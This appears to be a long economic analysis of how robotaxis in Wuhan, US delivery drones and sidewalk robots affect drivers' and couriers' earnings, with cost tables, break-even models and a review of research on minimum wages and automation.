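California has given Uber and Lyft drivers the right to bargain collectively. *California rideshare drivers join counterparts in unionization push* (Buhl, 2026) attributes the organizing effort to low pay, gas prices and the platforms' secrecy about how they calculate pay. A contract could help drivers even if robotaxis are not the cause of their problems. But if platforms passed the cost of higher pay on to riders, human-driven rides would lose some of their price advantage over Waymo. In San Francisco,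 a 13 percent increase in Uber's fares would eliminate that advantage.

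## Apollo Go and taxi drivers in Wuhan

The most direct estimate of how robotaxis affect human drivers' income comes from Wuhan, a city of about ten million people in central China. The search engine company Baidu runs a robotaxi service there called Apollo Go. Yu et al. found that the service reduced taxi drivers' average daily income by 10.9 percent, even though it provided only a small share of the city's rides.

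### How the service grew

Baidu launched Apollo Go in August 2021. A year later, Wuhan allowed it to charge for rides with nobody at the wheel. At first, five cars offered these rides, only during the day and in one outlying district. By July 2024 it had about 400 cars and ran around the clock, according to Shine's *Driverless taxis augur a new road ahead*. FintecDaily (2026) puts its service area at 3,000 square kilometers, roughly a third of the municipality.

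South China Morning Post's *In Wuhan, driverless taxis offer a peek into the future* notes that the fleet was still tiny compared with the city's 18,000 licensed taxis and tens of thousands of ride-hailing cars. China Policy's *social science scholars against robotaxi over unemployment* gives 3,900 robotaxi orders a day in Wuhan, compared with 388,000 ride-hailing orders. It also cites a projection of 16,800 a day by the end of 2024, or 4.3 percent of the ride-hailing total. With 400 cars, 3,900 orders a day is about ten per car. KrASIA's *Does autonomous driving solve the ride-hailing industry's woes, or make them worse?* attributes to the provincial government a figure of more than 20 rides per car per day, which probably describes the busiest cars or days.

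Apollo Go is also small nationally. It had completed 23 million orders in total by September 2026, while Chinese ride-hailing drivers handle about 30.8 million every day, according to Huxiu (September 2026).

Lin, Dong and Tang (2025), in *How Urban Planning and Governance Reshape Future Mobility*, compared Apollo Go in Wuhan with Waymo in San Francisco. They found that Apollo Go had expanded faster and covered a larger area, and concluded that technology was not the main reason. In China, robotaxis are part of a national economic strategy, and Wuhan's officials promoted the industry and coordinated the infrastructure. Waymo grew in a market-driven system with several layers of regulation. A comparison of two cities can't establish how much each factor matters, since the cities also differ in wages, fares and street layout. But it suggests that forecasts of how many drivers will be displaced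 need to consider what governments permit as well as what a robotaxi costs.

In June 2024 the taxi company Wuhan Jianshe petitioned the city's transport authorities to limit robotaxis. It said that its drivers' income had fallen and that four of its 159 taxis had stopped running since April. The company had an interest in blaming a competitor, and the four taxis could have stopped running for other reasons.

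### What riders pay and what Baidu loses

Apollo Go attracted passengers with low fares. One rider interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) said a trip costing about 30 yuan by taxi, a little over $4, cost seven or eight yuan by robotaxi. Another described coupons for 30 or 40 percent off. Qianjiang Evening News (2024) published a customer's bill for a 9.2-kilometer ride, on which discounts had reduced the price from 54.77 yuan to 17.23, or 1.87 yuan per kilometer. The full price was almost 6 yuan per kilometer, well above ordinary taxi fares, so the discount makes the saving over a taxi look larger than it was.

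At such fares, Baidu lost money on its older cars. A Reuters report in Khaleej Times put the annual loss per car in Wuhan at almost $11,000 in 2024, but said a cheaper model could earn nearly $16,000. More detailed estimates from the brokerage Shenwan Hongyuan, reproduced by the Chinese car site AutocarMax (2026), assume that each car drives 160 kilometers a day with passengers.

| Yuan per car | Fifth generation | Sixth generation | Seventh generation |
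|---|---|---|---|
| Price of the car | 480,000 | 200,000 | 180,000 |
| Fare per kilometer | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Daily revenue | 240 | 288 | 320 |
| Daily cost | 575 | 294 | 254 |
| Daily profit or loss | −335 | −6 | +66 |

The fifth-generation car loses an estimated 122,000 yuan (about $18,000) a year, well above the Reuters figure. Both estimates are uncertain, and FintecDaily reports that Apollo Go's Wuhan cars already cover their own costs.

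Nearly half of the improvement from the fifth generation to the sixth comes from labor. Daily labor cost per car falls from 230 yuan to 77, almost exactly a third of the earlier figure, which fits a rule that one remote safety supervisor may watch at most three cars. At 20 rides a day each, three cars do the work of four or five ride-hailing drivers in Guangzhou, where drivers average 13.45 orders a day, according to Huxiu. The number of supervisor jobs would then be a little over a fifth of the number of driving jobs replaced, not counting the people who clean and repair the cars.

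The seventh-generation car's profit also depends on higher fares. At 1.5 yuan per kilometer, it would lose 14 yuan a day. So Baidu can probably offer fares close to the 1.87 yuan on the published bill, but not rides at a quarter of the taxi fare.

### What the income study measured

Yu et al. collected more than 200,000 daily observations of taxi drivers and their income, equivalent to following about 550 drivers for a year. They used difference-in-differences to estimate the short-run effect of the robotaxis' arrival. They think reduced demand for taxis likely caused the 10.9 percent fall.

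They also surveyed taxi drivers and found that robotaxis increased working hours and stress, reduced job satisfaction, and encouraged drivers to look for other work. If hours rose, hourly earnings fell by more than daily earnings. For example, a driver who worked 5 percent longer and earned 10.9 percent less per day would have earned about 15 percent less per hour. But the survey relies on drivers' own explanations, and drivers in Wuhan are no better able than those in Atlanta to tell why they have fewer passengers.

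With so many observations, chance differences between drivers are unlikely to explain the result. But a large sample doesn't rule out the possibility that something else reduced income across the whole city at the same time. Ruling that out depends heavily on the comparison group, and the study's abstract doesn't give the group or the period of the data.

If the comparison drivers worked in other cities, the estimate would also include the effect of anything else that hurt taxis more in Wuhan than in those cities. Comparing with drivers in parts of Wuhan without robotaxis would be better in one respect, because they would have shared most citywide problems. But displaced drivers could have moved into those areas, which would make the study understate the loss.

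### Could so few robotaxis have this effect?

If we assume that each of Wuhan's 18,000 taxis gives 25 rides a day, together they give about 450,000. The table shows how many of those rides they would lose if every robotaxi passenger would otherwise have taken a taxi.

| Robotaxi rides per day | Source of the figure | Share of taxi rides lost, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 3,900 | Reported orders | 0.9% |
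| 8,000 | 400 cars at 20 rides each | 1.8% |
| 16,800 | Projection for the end of 2024 | 3.7% |

These are upper limits, because some robotaxi passengers would have used a ride-hailing app, taken a bus or stayed at home. Taxis would lose 10.9 percent of their rides only if robotaxis took about 49,000 rides a day from them, six times as many as 400 busy cars could provide.

If Yu et al. measured income after costs, that would explain part of the gap. Many Chinese taxi drivers pay their company a rent that doesn't fall when they have fewer passengers. If rent and other fixed costs take half of a driver's fares, a 5.5 percent fall in fares is enough to reduce take-home income by 10.9 percent. Robotaxis would still have to take about 24,500 rides a day to cause that fall in fares.

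Robotaxis may also have been concentrated in certain districts. If all 8,000 rides were in areas that normally produce a fifth of taxi rides, taxis there could have lost up to 8.9 percent of their business. Such concentration could explain the result if most of the affected drivers in the study worked in those areas. It can't explain a citywide average, since smaller losses in the other districts would offset the heavy losses in these.

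Cheap robotaxi rides could also have reduced the fares that human drivers received. If taxis lost 2 percent of their rides and the average fare fell by 9 percent, drivers' income would fall by almost 11 percent. Ride-hailing companies can cut prices quickly, which would reduce what drivers earn from app bookings. Cities usually regulate taxi meter fares, so fares from street hails should fall less. Data on fares per trip would show whether fares fell.

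Competition from human ride-hailing drivers is at least as plausible an explanation. China had 6.57 million registered ride-hailing drivers in December 2023, 29 percent more than a year earlier, according to China Policy. By October 2024 the number had reached 7.48 million, Huxiu (October 2026) reports. Many license holders rarely drive. In Guangzhou, about 390,000 people have a license but only about 108,000 work on an average day. Even so, if ride-hailing in Wuhan had grown by 10 percent and taken all the extra rides from taxis, taxis would have lost 38,800 rides a day, nearly five times as many as 400 busy robotaxis could take. Wuhan's transport authority was also among those that warned newcomers that the market was full.

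A weak economy would have both added drivers and reduced the number of passengers. Liu Yi, a 36-year-old from Wuhan, told Reuters he had begun driving part-time in 2024 because construction work had slowed. He expected robotaxis to make things worse and said "everyone will go hungry". The study's method removes the effects of new drivers and a weak economy only if both affected the comparison group equally.

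Robotaxis probably reduced taxi drivers' income in the districts where they were common. A citywide income loss of 10.9 percent from robotaxis alone is hard to reconcile with the number of rides. A loss of one to four percent is more plausible, unless robotaxis also pushed fares down.

### The failure of March 2026

On the evening of March 31, 2026, Apollo Go cars across Wuhan stopped in traffic. Some sat in the main lanes of the Third Ring Expressway for more than 30 minutes with passengers inside, and other vehicles rear-ended them, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). The AI Incident Database lists at least 100 affected cars. The city's traffic police said the preliminary cause was a system malfunction and reported no injuries.

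One passenger said that the emergency button repeatedly cut off the call and that reaching customer service took more than 20 attempts, according to press reports that iFeng summarized. Another, whom FintecDaily quotes, got through in seconds, learned of a network fault, and left through a door that opened normally.

Apollo Go suspended all rides in Wuhan the next day. In April, national authorities also stopped issuing new robotaxi permits. They had resumed issuing them by July 23, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026). In early August, passengers could again order Apollo Go cars in three outer parts of Wuhan: the economic development zone, Caidian and Hanyang. Service was patchy, and some people in Caidian waited a long time after ordering without getting a car. By early September, Baidu had still not explained what caused the failure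 or what it had changed.

The four months without robotaxis were a good opportunity to check Yu et al.'s estimate. The cars were removed suddenly by a software fault that was unrelated to the local economy or the number of human drivers. If robotaxis had been reducing drivers' income by 10.9 percent, their removal should have raised it by about 12 percent compared with similar cities, whereas a 2 percent reduction would imply a rise of only about 2 percent. A researcher would have to allow for changes in the fleet since the original study, but taxi companies' daily records should be enough for a first attempt.

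Nobody seems to have published such a measurement. IANS's *AI Job Losses in China* (2026), summarizing a Guardian report by Amy Hawkins, says that the withdrawal brought drivers some relief and that they got their jobs back, but it gives no figures for jobs or income.

### Should China slow robotaxis down?

The argument for slowing the robotaxi rollout is based largely on drivers' circumstances. The China New Employment Forms Research Center surveyed more than 5,400 ride-hailing drivers in 13 provinces, according to Huxiu (October 2026). Their average age was 39.8, 77 percent had taken up the work after losing a job, and 62.8 percent were the only employed person in their family. Nie Huihua, an economist at Renmin University, calls ride-hailing the last hope of the unemployed and argues that AI usually benefits owners of capital more than workers. Sun Liping, a sociologist at Tsinghua University,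 thinks livelihoods and social stability should come before technological progress while the economy is weak. Wu Jing, a philosopher at Nanjing Normal University, doubts that robotaxis meet a real need in a market with too many drivers already.

He Bin, an economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, disagrees. According to China Policy's summary, he argues that a slower rollout would hurt technology companies and their programmers, and that ride-hailing drivers can find other jobs. He adds that these drivers took business from taxi drivers, and that protecting them would put short-term interests ahead of long-term ones.

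His historical point is sound. *From Taxi to Didi* (Xiong and Qiao, 2025) reports that the price of a taxi license in Qingdao fell from 600,000 yuan in 2013 to 300,000 by mid-2015 as ride-hailing grew. But the research, which included 339 interviews in 21 cities, also shows that Chinese governments intervened to help taxi drivers. After taxi drivers went on strike and blocked roads, some cities capped the number of ride-hailing cars or required commercial licenses. Others subsidized electric cars for taxi drivers, which helped them compete. Ride-hailing still grew enormously, so moderate limits need not stop a technology.

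He is less convincing on other jobs. People who started driving because they had lost their previous jobs are unlikely to have good alternatives, especially if many of them have to look for work at the same time. ThePrint quotes Wang Guoqiang, a 63-year-old Wuhan driver, describing ride-hailing as "work for the lowest class".

However, limiting robotaxis at their present scale would do little for drivers. Huxiu (September 2026) reports that drivers in Shenzhen average about 13 orders a day and need 18 to 20 to cover their costs. If robotaxis provided 4 percent of rides and all those passengers returned to human drivers, the average would rise to about 13.5. Most of the shortfall would remain because too many drivers are competing for too few passengers. The stronger reason for limits is to slow future growth, so that drivers can leave the trade gradually and fewer new ones take out loans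 for cars.

The national government has moved a little toward caution. On October 23, 2026, the State Council, China's cabinet, told local governments to be careful about how widely and how fast labor-intensive industries adopt AI, and to minimize disruption to workers. Farquharson (2026), in *China's AI Jobs Problem*, considers it new for such an authoritative body to make so clear a call, though overall policy still strongly favors the spread of AI. The Huxiu article from October proposes more specific measures: public assessments of how each expansion would affect employment, company-funded retraining, and priority for former drivers in dispatch and maintenance jobs. At one supervisor for every three cars, those jobs could employ only a minority of the people displaced.

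## Drone delivery and the work of couriers

A delivery drone, like a robotaxi, takes over the driving, but someone still has to pack each order and usually load it onto the aircraft. The main American networks belong to Amazon, Alphabet's Wing, and Zipline, which began by flying blood and vaccines to hospitals in Rwanda. American drones probably made between 10,000 and 20,000 deliveries a day in late 2026, while people made tens of millions. There seems to be no study of how drones have affected couriers' jobs or earnings.

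### From the store to the lawn

At a Walmart store that uses Wing, a Walmart or Wing employee collects the order, packs it and carries it to a fenced area in the parking lot. A Wing employee then loads it onto a drone, a Wing manager told Asplund in 2025 (*Director of Business Operations at Wing on scaling last‑mile drone delivery*). The drone flies itself to the customer's home, hovers about 25 feet up and lowers a carton on a tether. Wing is also introducing an "autoloader", a simple stand from which the drone picks up the package without an employee's help.

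Zipline's drone stays about 300 feet up and lowers a small pod that steers itself to the ground with thrusters. Amazon's drone takes off from an Amazon warehouse, descends to about 13 feet and drops the package. The figures in the table come from Axios' *Drone delivery's next challenge*.

| | Wing | Zipline | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of the drone | 17 lb | 55 lb | 78 lb |
| Maximum load | 5 lb | 8 lb | 5 lb |
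| Operating radius | 12 miles | 10 miles | 7.5 miles |
| Top speed | 60 mph | 70 mph | 73 mph |
| Noise during delivery, at 50 feet | 84 dB | 79 dB | 88 dB |

Besides picking, packing and loading, people maintain the drones and monitor the flights remotely. Some of the work left to people is work a courier does on foot. When a reporter tried Zipline in Texas, Zipline employees were hurrying between shops to make sure pickups went smoothly, according to DroneXL, a drone news site.

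Many online orders are light enough for drones to carry. Inbound Logistics' *Delivering the Future* (2026) estimates that the average online order weighs between one and three pounds. Even if the mean is three pounds, at least 40 percent of orders must weigh less than five pounds and at least 62 percent less than eight, or the mean would be higher. The true shares are probably much larger, because a few heavy orders raise the mean. Most meals for one or two people are also light enough, but a week's groceries are not.

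A drone needs a clear space to put an order down, which many apartment residents don't have. DoorDash, the meal delivery platform, said that couriers still handle the vast majority of its orders, including large ones and those to apartment buildings (Sataua, 2026, *Amazon, Uber, DoorDash, and Walmart are taking the delivery wars*). Drones are therefore most likely to take light orders to suburban houses.

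### How many deliveries drones make

Walmart had completed more than two million drone deliveries by November 5, 2026, according to Ohlemeier (2026), in *Walmart Expands Nation’s Largest Retail Drone Delivery Operation*. It had announced its first million only on May 29. Wing and Zipline fly for Walmart, and both are expanding:

- Wing's service with Walmart reaches more than three million customers, and the companies plan to offer it from more than 270 stores, according to Compton (2026), in *Walmart expands drone delivery to 2 major US cities*.
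- Zipline serves 21 Walmart sites in Texas and Arkansas and has agreed to add 300 more. It made more than a million deliveries around Dallas in 2026, as Dina (2026), in *Zipline nearly triples its value to $21.5bn as Walmart adds 300 sites*, reports.
- Amazon flew from 11 locations in August and planned to reach nearly 500 cities and towns by the end of the year, according to Greenawalt (2026), in *Amazon Prime Air drone delivery is expanding to nearly 500 US cities*.

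No official count of daily drone deliveries seems to exist, but company figures allow a rough estimate. Walmart's second million drone deliveries took about three to five months, or roughly 6,000 to 11,000 a day. Amazon had delivered "hundreds of thousands" of packages by mid-August, or between 1,000 and 4,000 a day. Zipline's restaurant orders add perhaps a few thousand more a day.

| | Deliveries per day |
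|---|---|
| Zipline worldwide, August 2026 | 4,320 |
| All US drones, late 2026 (rough estimate) | 10,000–20,000 |
| Uber and Zipline's US target for the end of 2029 | 1,000,000 |
| US instant deliveries, such as meals and groceries | 15 million |
| Amazon packages in the US | nearly 20 million |

Zipline estimates that there are 5.5 billion instant deliveries a year, not counting those by Amazon, UPS and FedEx. At 20,000 a day, drone deliveries would be 0.13 percent of instant deliveries. Including Amazon's packages cuts the share to less than 0.06 percent, and including those of UPS, FedEx and the Postal Service would reduce it further. The target of a million drone deliveries a day would equal 6.6 percent of today's instant deliveries.

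DroneXL (2026) calculates that Zipline would have to grow by about 14 percent every month from its August rate until the end of 2029 to reach the target. Zipline has recently been growing at least that fast. It made about 700,000 deliveries worldwide between January and mid-August, so at least 300,000 of its one million Dallas deliveries must have come in the following eleven or twelve weeks. That is almost 4,000 a day in one metropolitan area, and perhaps twice that if many of the earlier deliveries were elsewhere.

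Keeping up that pace would be much harder. If Zipline makes 6,000 deliveries a day from about 20 sites around Dallas, each site handles about 300. With all 300 new Walmart sites open and equally busy, Zipline would make about 96,000 a day, a tenth of the target. At 25 deliveries per drone per day, it would need 40,000 drones to make a million deliveries a day, which is two years' output from a factory that can make up to 20,000 a year.

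### Costs, prices and claims

Published figures for a drone delivery range from $1 to $63, partly because they include prices, costs and targets. Most of the figures in the table come from DroneXL.

| Figure | Per delivery | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Zipline's fee in Texas | $0.99 plus 20% of the order, up to $6 | Price to the customer |
| Amazon's fee | $9.99 for Prime members, $14.99 for others | Price to the customer |
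| Amazon's internal projection, reported in 2024 | about $63 | Company's cost estimate |
| Manna, an Irish drone company | about $4 | Company's claim about its present cost |
| Zipline's chief executive | about $1 | Company's claim about cost at scale |
| McKinsey, 2023 | about $13.50 | Outside estimate for a single package |
| McKinsey, about 20 drones per operator | $1.50–$2 | Outside projection |

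Zipline's fee on a $7 burrito would be $2.39, but we can infer little from it about the cost of the flight, because the restaurant and investors may each pay part of that cost. Amazon's fees in the table were far below its projected cost.

McKinsey's two estimates show why the number of drones per operator matters so much. Suppose the $13.50 estimate assumes one operator per drone, and that only the operator's share of the cost changes as they take on more. With $1.75 as the cost at 20 drones, the operator's time would account for $12.37 of the original $13.50, and everything else for $1.13. The cost of a delivery with n drones per operator would then be

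cost = $1.13 + $12.37 / n.

Five drones per operator would reduce the cost to $3.61. Going from 20 drones per operator to 40 would save only 31 cents, because at that point loading, maintenance and the aircraft would affect the cost more than supervision. Manna already has one operator overseeing up to 20 drones, yet it puts its costs at about twice McKinsey's projection. This suggests that McKinsey may have underestimated the other costs.

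McKinsey compares its drone delivery figure of $1.50 to $2 with the cost of a van that carries 100 packages per trip. A van driver's wages cover many parcels per trip, while a meal courier often makes a trip for one order. Drones are therefore a more immediate threat to app couriers than to most of the delivery drivers whose jobs the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects to grow by 7 percent.

### A drone site compared with a courier

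The example is a site with 12 drones that is open 14 hours a day, every day of the year. It has one loader, who earns the median wage for hand laborers. Each remote supervisor watches 20 drones, so the site needs 0.6 of a supervisor at any time. Both wages include an extra 20% for payroll taxes and benefits. The supervisor's wage and the costs of the drones, the site and each flight are guesses.

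| Cost | Assumption | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| Drones | $30,000 each, lasting three years | $120,000 |
| Site and chargers | | $60,000 |
| Loader | $22.05 an hour | $112,700 |
| Remote supervisor | $42 an hour, 0.6 of a position | $128,800 |
| Total before flight costs | | $421,500 |

Each flight adds $1 for electricity, batteries, repairs and insurance. At 100 deliveries a day, each one costs $12.55. At 400 a day, the cost falls to $3.89 because the same staff and equipment handle four times as many orders.

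Couriers in Seattle received $5.37 in base pay per task before the city set a minimum. The drone site's cost per delivery would match that at about 264 deliveries a day. If the rules allowed a supervisor to watch only five drones, the cost per delivery at 400 deliveries a day would rise to $6.53, and the courier would be cheaper again. The comparison may be different for customers, because couriers usually expect tips.

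### Flights beyond the operator's sight

American companies can already deliver by drone beyond the operator's sight, but only with exemptions from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and certification as an air carrier. Reason's *Government regulations are keeping drone delivery grounded* (2026) criticizes the certification requirement as airline-level certification for small drones. The carrier's permission must also name each metropolitan area it serves. Zipline obtained its approval to fly out of sight in all 50 states one exemption at a time.

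The FAA proposed a general rule, Part 108, in August 2025. It would allow flights at or below 400 feet in FAA-approved areas, from fixed sites with controlled access. DroneXL expects the rule to let one person supervise many aircraft instead of a few, and to replace much of the site-by-site negotiation. The FAA missed its December 7 deadline for the final rule, which had been under White House review since July 10 and was still there on December 8 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

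Private pilots object that the proposal would, under some circumstances, require a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position to give way to a drone. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association wants drones to detect and avoid every aircraft, whether or not it broadcasts. The proposal makes exceptions near airports and in some busy airspace (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

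The delay probably slows the spread of drones without stopping it. Zipline and Wing can keep using their existing permissions, while newer companies have more to gain from a general rule.

### Neighbors, noise and weather

Cities can block a drone launch site even when the operator has federal permission to fly. Wing's manager says the company needs the municipality's approval for each new Walmart store. In McKinney, Texas, the city council rejected one Zipline site in March 2025 and approved it in April, but deliveries didn't begin until November. Most towns around Dallas were less resistant, according to DroneXL, but a plan that depends on thousands of sites could still lose a lot of time to delays like McKinney's.

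Noise is one reason people oppose drone delivery. A sound 10 decibels higher usually seems about twice as loud, so Amazon's drone sounds nearly twice as loud as Zipline's during a delivery. Accidents could also increase opposition. DroneXL lists six significant incidents involving Amazon's drones in 2025, including a collision with a crane that started a fire.

People order more food in bad weather, which can keep drones from flying. The Wing manager said in 2025 that the company's drones could fly in light rain and moderate wind, at temperatures between freezing and 100°F, and that no major company could fly at night or in bad weather. Those limits have since eased. Uber Eats and Zipline began deliveries in a suburb of Houston on November 17, 2026, offering service until 10 p.m. and using drones designed to fly in rain, according to ABC News' *Uber Eats launches new drone delivery service*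 (2026). But as long as drones cannot fly in storms, platforms will need couriers on some of the busiest evenings.

### Do drones replace couriers or create new orders?

Drones replace some courier trips, but not every drone delivery would otherwise have gone to a courier. Walmart promotes its drone service for things like coffee and missing cake frosting, which many customers would otherwise drive to the store for or do without. A large part of its two million drone deliveries may therefore not have taken any work from couriers.

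Zipline has published the most relevant figures for restaurants. At a group of its longest-standing partners, delivery sales rose by 26 percent between March and October 2026, and Zipline orders made up 80 percent of the increase. For every $100 of delivered food these restaurants sold in March, they sold about $21 more through Zipline and about $5 more through other deliveries in October. Couriers therefore don't seem to have lost business at these restaurants overall.

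However, courier sales might have risen by more than $5 without the drones. Customers could also have switched from other restaurants, whose couriers would then have lost orders. Zipline chose the group of restaurants and did not publish a comparison with similar ones, so the figures don't show how many of Zipline's orders were new.

Zipline expects much larger growth in demand, projecting 55 billion deliveries a year, ten times the present number of instant deliveries, if the rest of the country ordered as people around Dallas do. That would be about three a week for every American, including children, but only the top quarter of Wing's customers order that often, according to Retail TouchPoints' *Walmart to Expand Drone Delivery to 150 More Stores in 2026* (2026). The projection is therefore a poor reason to assume that couriers will keep as many orders as they have now.

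If a courier completes two orders an hour, the example site's 400 deliveries a day would take couriers 200 hours. The drone site needs 22.4 hours of loading and supervision a day, plus some maintenance. If every drone order replaces a courier's trip, the site removes about nine hours of work for each hour it adds. If only one order in ten does, couriers lose 20 hours of work a day, which is fewer than the site adds.

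At the same speed, 20,000 drone deliveries a day equal the work of at most 1,750 full-time couriers nationwide. A million a day would equal the work of up to 87,500. Because many couriers work part-time, the number of people who lose some income could be much larger.

Researchers could use Walmart's 300 new Zipline sites to estimate how many courier trips drones replace. If the sites open at different times, a difference-in-differences study could compare couriers near each new site with couriers in places where none has opened yet. This would require data on orders, hours and earnings, which delivery platforms and Gridwise already collect.

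### Sidewalk robots

Sidewalk robots compete with drones for short trips and could reach some of the customers that drones can't. These small wheeled machines navigate with cameras and other sensors. The merchant's staff put the order inside, and the customer takes it out when the robot arrives. Starship's robots deliver groceries around Helsinki, and DoorDash has developed its own robot, Dot. Uber plans to assign each order to a courier, a sidewalk robot or a drone, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Uber and Zipline Partner to Scale Drone Delivery Across the U.S*.

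A sidewalk robot can wait outside an apartment building and doesn't need the FAA's permission, though it may need the city's. Its main disadvantage is speed. At four miles an hour, it takes 30 minutes to reach a customer one mile away and return, or perhaps 45 minutes with loading and handover. A drone might take 15 minutes in all.

Slow trips also make supervision more expensive. For a machine in constant use, the supervision cost per delivery is the supervisor's hourly cost times the trip length in hours, divided by the number of machines they watch. At $42 an hour and 20 machines per person, that is about 50 cents for the drone and $1.60 for the robot. Robots can offset this higher cost if they need less supervision, which is plausible because a robot that runs into trouble can usually stop and wait, while a drone has to stay in the air or land safely.

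If both machines succeed, couriers could lose light suburban orders and short trips in dense neighborhoods. They would keep more of the heavy, long and awkward deliveries, which may pay more each but also take longer.

### What Seattle's minimum pay did to couriers' earnings

The best evidence of how couriers' earnings adjust comes from a Seattle pay rule unrelated to drones. Since January 2024, platforms have had to pay at least $5 per delivery task, or 44 cents a minute plus 74 cents a mile if that is more. A 20-minute, three-mile delivery therefore pays at least $11.02 before tips.

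In NBER's *Impact of Minimum Pay Rules on Gig Delivery Drivers* (2026), Yuan An, Andrew Garin and Brian Kovak compared drivers who had worked mostly in Seattle with drivers elsewhere in Washington state. Their data covered 2.8 million tasks by nearly 6,000 workers between August 2023 and July 2024. Average base pay in Seattle more than doubled, from $5.37 to $12.52 per task, but lower tips offset over a third of the increase.

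The more active drivers also completed at least 20 percent fewer tasks a month. They waited about five minutes longer between tasks and spent a smaller share of their time on paid work. Their monthly earnings barely changed. Higher pay per task had attracted new couriers, who within three months were completing most of Seattle's deliveries.

Pay per task is a poor measure of what app couriers earn, because almost anyone can start delivering, and new couriers leave fewer orders for each. If drones took some of the orders, couriers could be affected in the same way as ride-hailing drivers. Their hourly earnings would fall first, and later, as people left, the effect would mostly be fewer couriers.

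The Seattle study shows that couriers join quickly when pay rises, but it does not show how quickly they leave when pay falls. Total hours on the apps did not decline although existing drivers got fewer tasks, perhaps because each task paid more. People who deliver between other jobs can probably leave easily, but those who depend on the apps for most of their income may have to accept lower earnings for much longer.

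Pay rules also affect the choice between couriers and drones. At Seattle's new average base pay of $12.52, the drone site in the example would break even at about 100 deliveries a day instead of 264. Wing and Walmart announced an expansion to the Seattle area in October 2026, but Seattle's pay rule covers only deliveries that start or end inside the city, which excludes many suburban orders.

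## How costs and adoption rates set the timing of job losses

Seattle's pay rule changed the cost of couriers relative to drones, although the drones stayed the same. Firms make the same kind of comparison before buying self-checkout machines, warehouse robots or robotaxis, so costs determine when they first have a reason to replace workers. Jobs usually disappear after a delay that depends on how fast firms adopt the machines, how fast demand grows and how many workers leave on their own.

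### The break-even point

A machine reaches its break-even point when its full cost per unit of service equals the wage cost of the same unit:

(K + M + L + E) / Q = w / q

On the left, K is the yearly capital cost (the price divided by the years the machine lasts), M is yearly upkeep, L is the yearly cost of the people the machine still needs, E is the yearly loss from errors or theft, and Q is the number of units served per year. On the right, w is a worker's hourly cost, and q is the number of units the worker serves per hour. A unit can be a grocery order, a parcel, a ride or a delivery.

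Higher wages raise the cost of both the workers a machine replaces and the workers most machines still need. In the self-checkout example, a store that replaces two staffed lanes needs one attendant, so it saves one position and spends $90,000 a year on machines and extra losses. It breaks even at a cashier's wage of $14.42 an hour. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports median cashier pay of $14.68 at gas stations and $16.45 in food and beverage stores, while the lowest-paid tenth of cashiers earn less than $11.79. The same machines could therefore pay for themselves in one town and lose money in another. Wages matter most when a machine is close to breaking even. A 10 percent raise would more than double this store's yearly gain, from $8,800 to about $18,700, but would increase the gain of a store that replaces three lanes by only 18 percent.

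Busier machines spread their fixed costs over more units, which is why the drone site's cost per delivery falls steeply as orders increase. The number of machines per supervisor can matter even more. Suppose a robotaxi gives 19 rides in 16 hours on the road, and a supervisor costs $42 an hour, as in the drone example. With one supervisor per car, supervision alone costs about $35 a ride, more than twice Lyft's average fare in San Francisco. It costs $11.80 a ride with three cars per supervisor, the limit in China, and $1.80 with 20.

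The table applies the comparison to the four technologies. Many of the costs are guesses, so the last column is a rough judgment.

| Machine | Result in the example | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-checkout | Breaks even at about two staffed lanes replaced | Past break-even in busy supermarkets, short of it in many small stores |
| Stowing robots | Pay back in 6.7 years at 2025 performance, 2.2 years at target | Near break-even in warehouses that run day and night |
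| Robotaxis | Cost $1.50–$1.70 per passenger mile, against fares of about $3.25 | Past it for daily operation, unclear once engineering and head-office costs count |
| Delivery drones | Break even at 264 deliveries a day if couriers get $5.37 per task | Near it at the busiest sites, such as Zipline's around Dallas |

### Do higher wages speed up automation?

Economists have used increases in the minimum wage to test whether more expensive labor leads employers to automate. Using American data from 1980 to 2015, Lordan and Neumark found in *People versus Machines* (2018) that a $1 increase in the minimum wage reduced the share of low-skilled workers' employment in easily automated jobs by 0.43 percentage points, and by 0.99 points in manufacturing. Some workers who had held such jobs were unemployed after the increase. Lordan found the same pattern in Britain in *People versus machines in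 the UK* (2019).

Minimum wage increases may now eliminate more low-wage routine jobs than they used to. In *The Evolution of Technological Substitution in Low-Wage Labor Markets*, Aaronson and Phelan (2020) compared increases before and after the 2008 financial crisis and found that losses of these jobs were twice as large in the later period. Jobs that involve dealing with people grew at the same time, which roughly made up for the losses among White and Asian American workers but not among other groups, especially Black workers. Aaronson and Phelan also warn that some of the new jobs may not last. A store that installs self-scanners needs staff to help customers, but fewer once customers have learned to use the machines.

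These studies track which jobs disappeared but not whether employers bought machines to replace them. A store that responded to a higher minimum wage by letting lines grow longer could look much the same in the data as one that automated. *Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* (2026), by Erik Brynjolfsson and four colleagues, provides more direct evidence because it tracks when manufacturers imported industrial robots. A 10 percent increase in the minimum wage raised robot adoption by about 8 percent relative to the average rate. If 1 percent of firms would otherwise have adopted robots, for example, the increase would raise that to 1.08 percent. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top AI economist who found ‘significant and disproportionate impact’ on entry-level jobs*, reports that the data covered about 240,000 firms and that the result was similar when the researchers compared firms on opposite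 sides of state borders. The researchers did not measure what happened to the workers.

Jobs at McDonald's are closer than factory jobs to the ones at stake here, and the restaurants show no such response. *Wages, Minimum Wages, and Price Pass-Through* (Ashenfelter and Jurajda, 2022) found no association between minimum wage increases and the adoption of touch-screen ordering. The restaurants raised prices instead, with a 10 percent increase in the minimum wage raising the price of a Big Mac by about 1.4 percent. A chain that plans its restaurants centrally may install the screens regardless of local wages.

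The evidence suggests that higher minimum wages lead some firms to automate sooner, though the effect is usually small and doesn't appear everywhere. This fits the break-even formula, in which a modest wage increase changes the decision only for firms that were already close to the break-even point.

### Why large companies automate first

Some of a machine's costs, particularly software development, hardly depend on how much it is used. In *Beyond AI Exposure*, Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) define the "minimum viable scale" as the number of units at which human and machine costs are equal. Their example is a small bakery with five bakers, who each earn $48,000 a year. Checking ingredients makes up about 6 percent of their work. A camera system that took over this task could save at most about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost to build and maintain.

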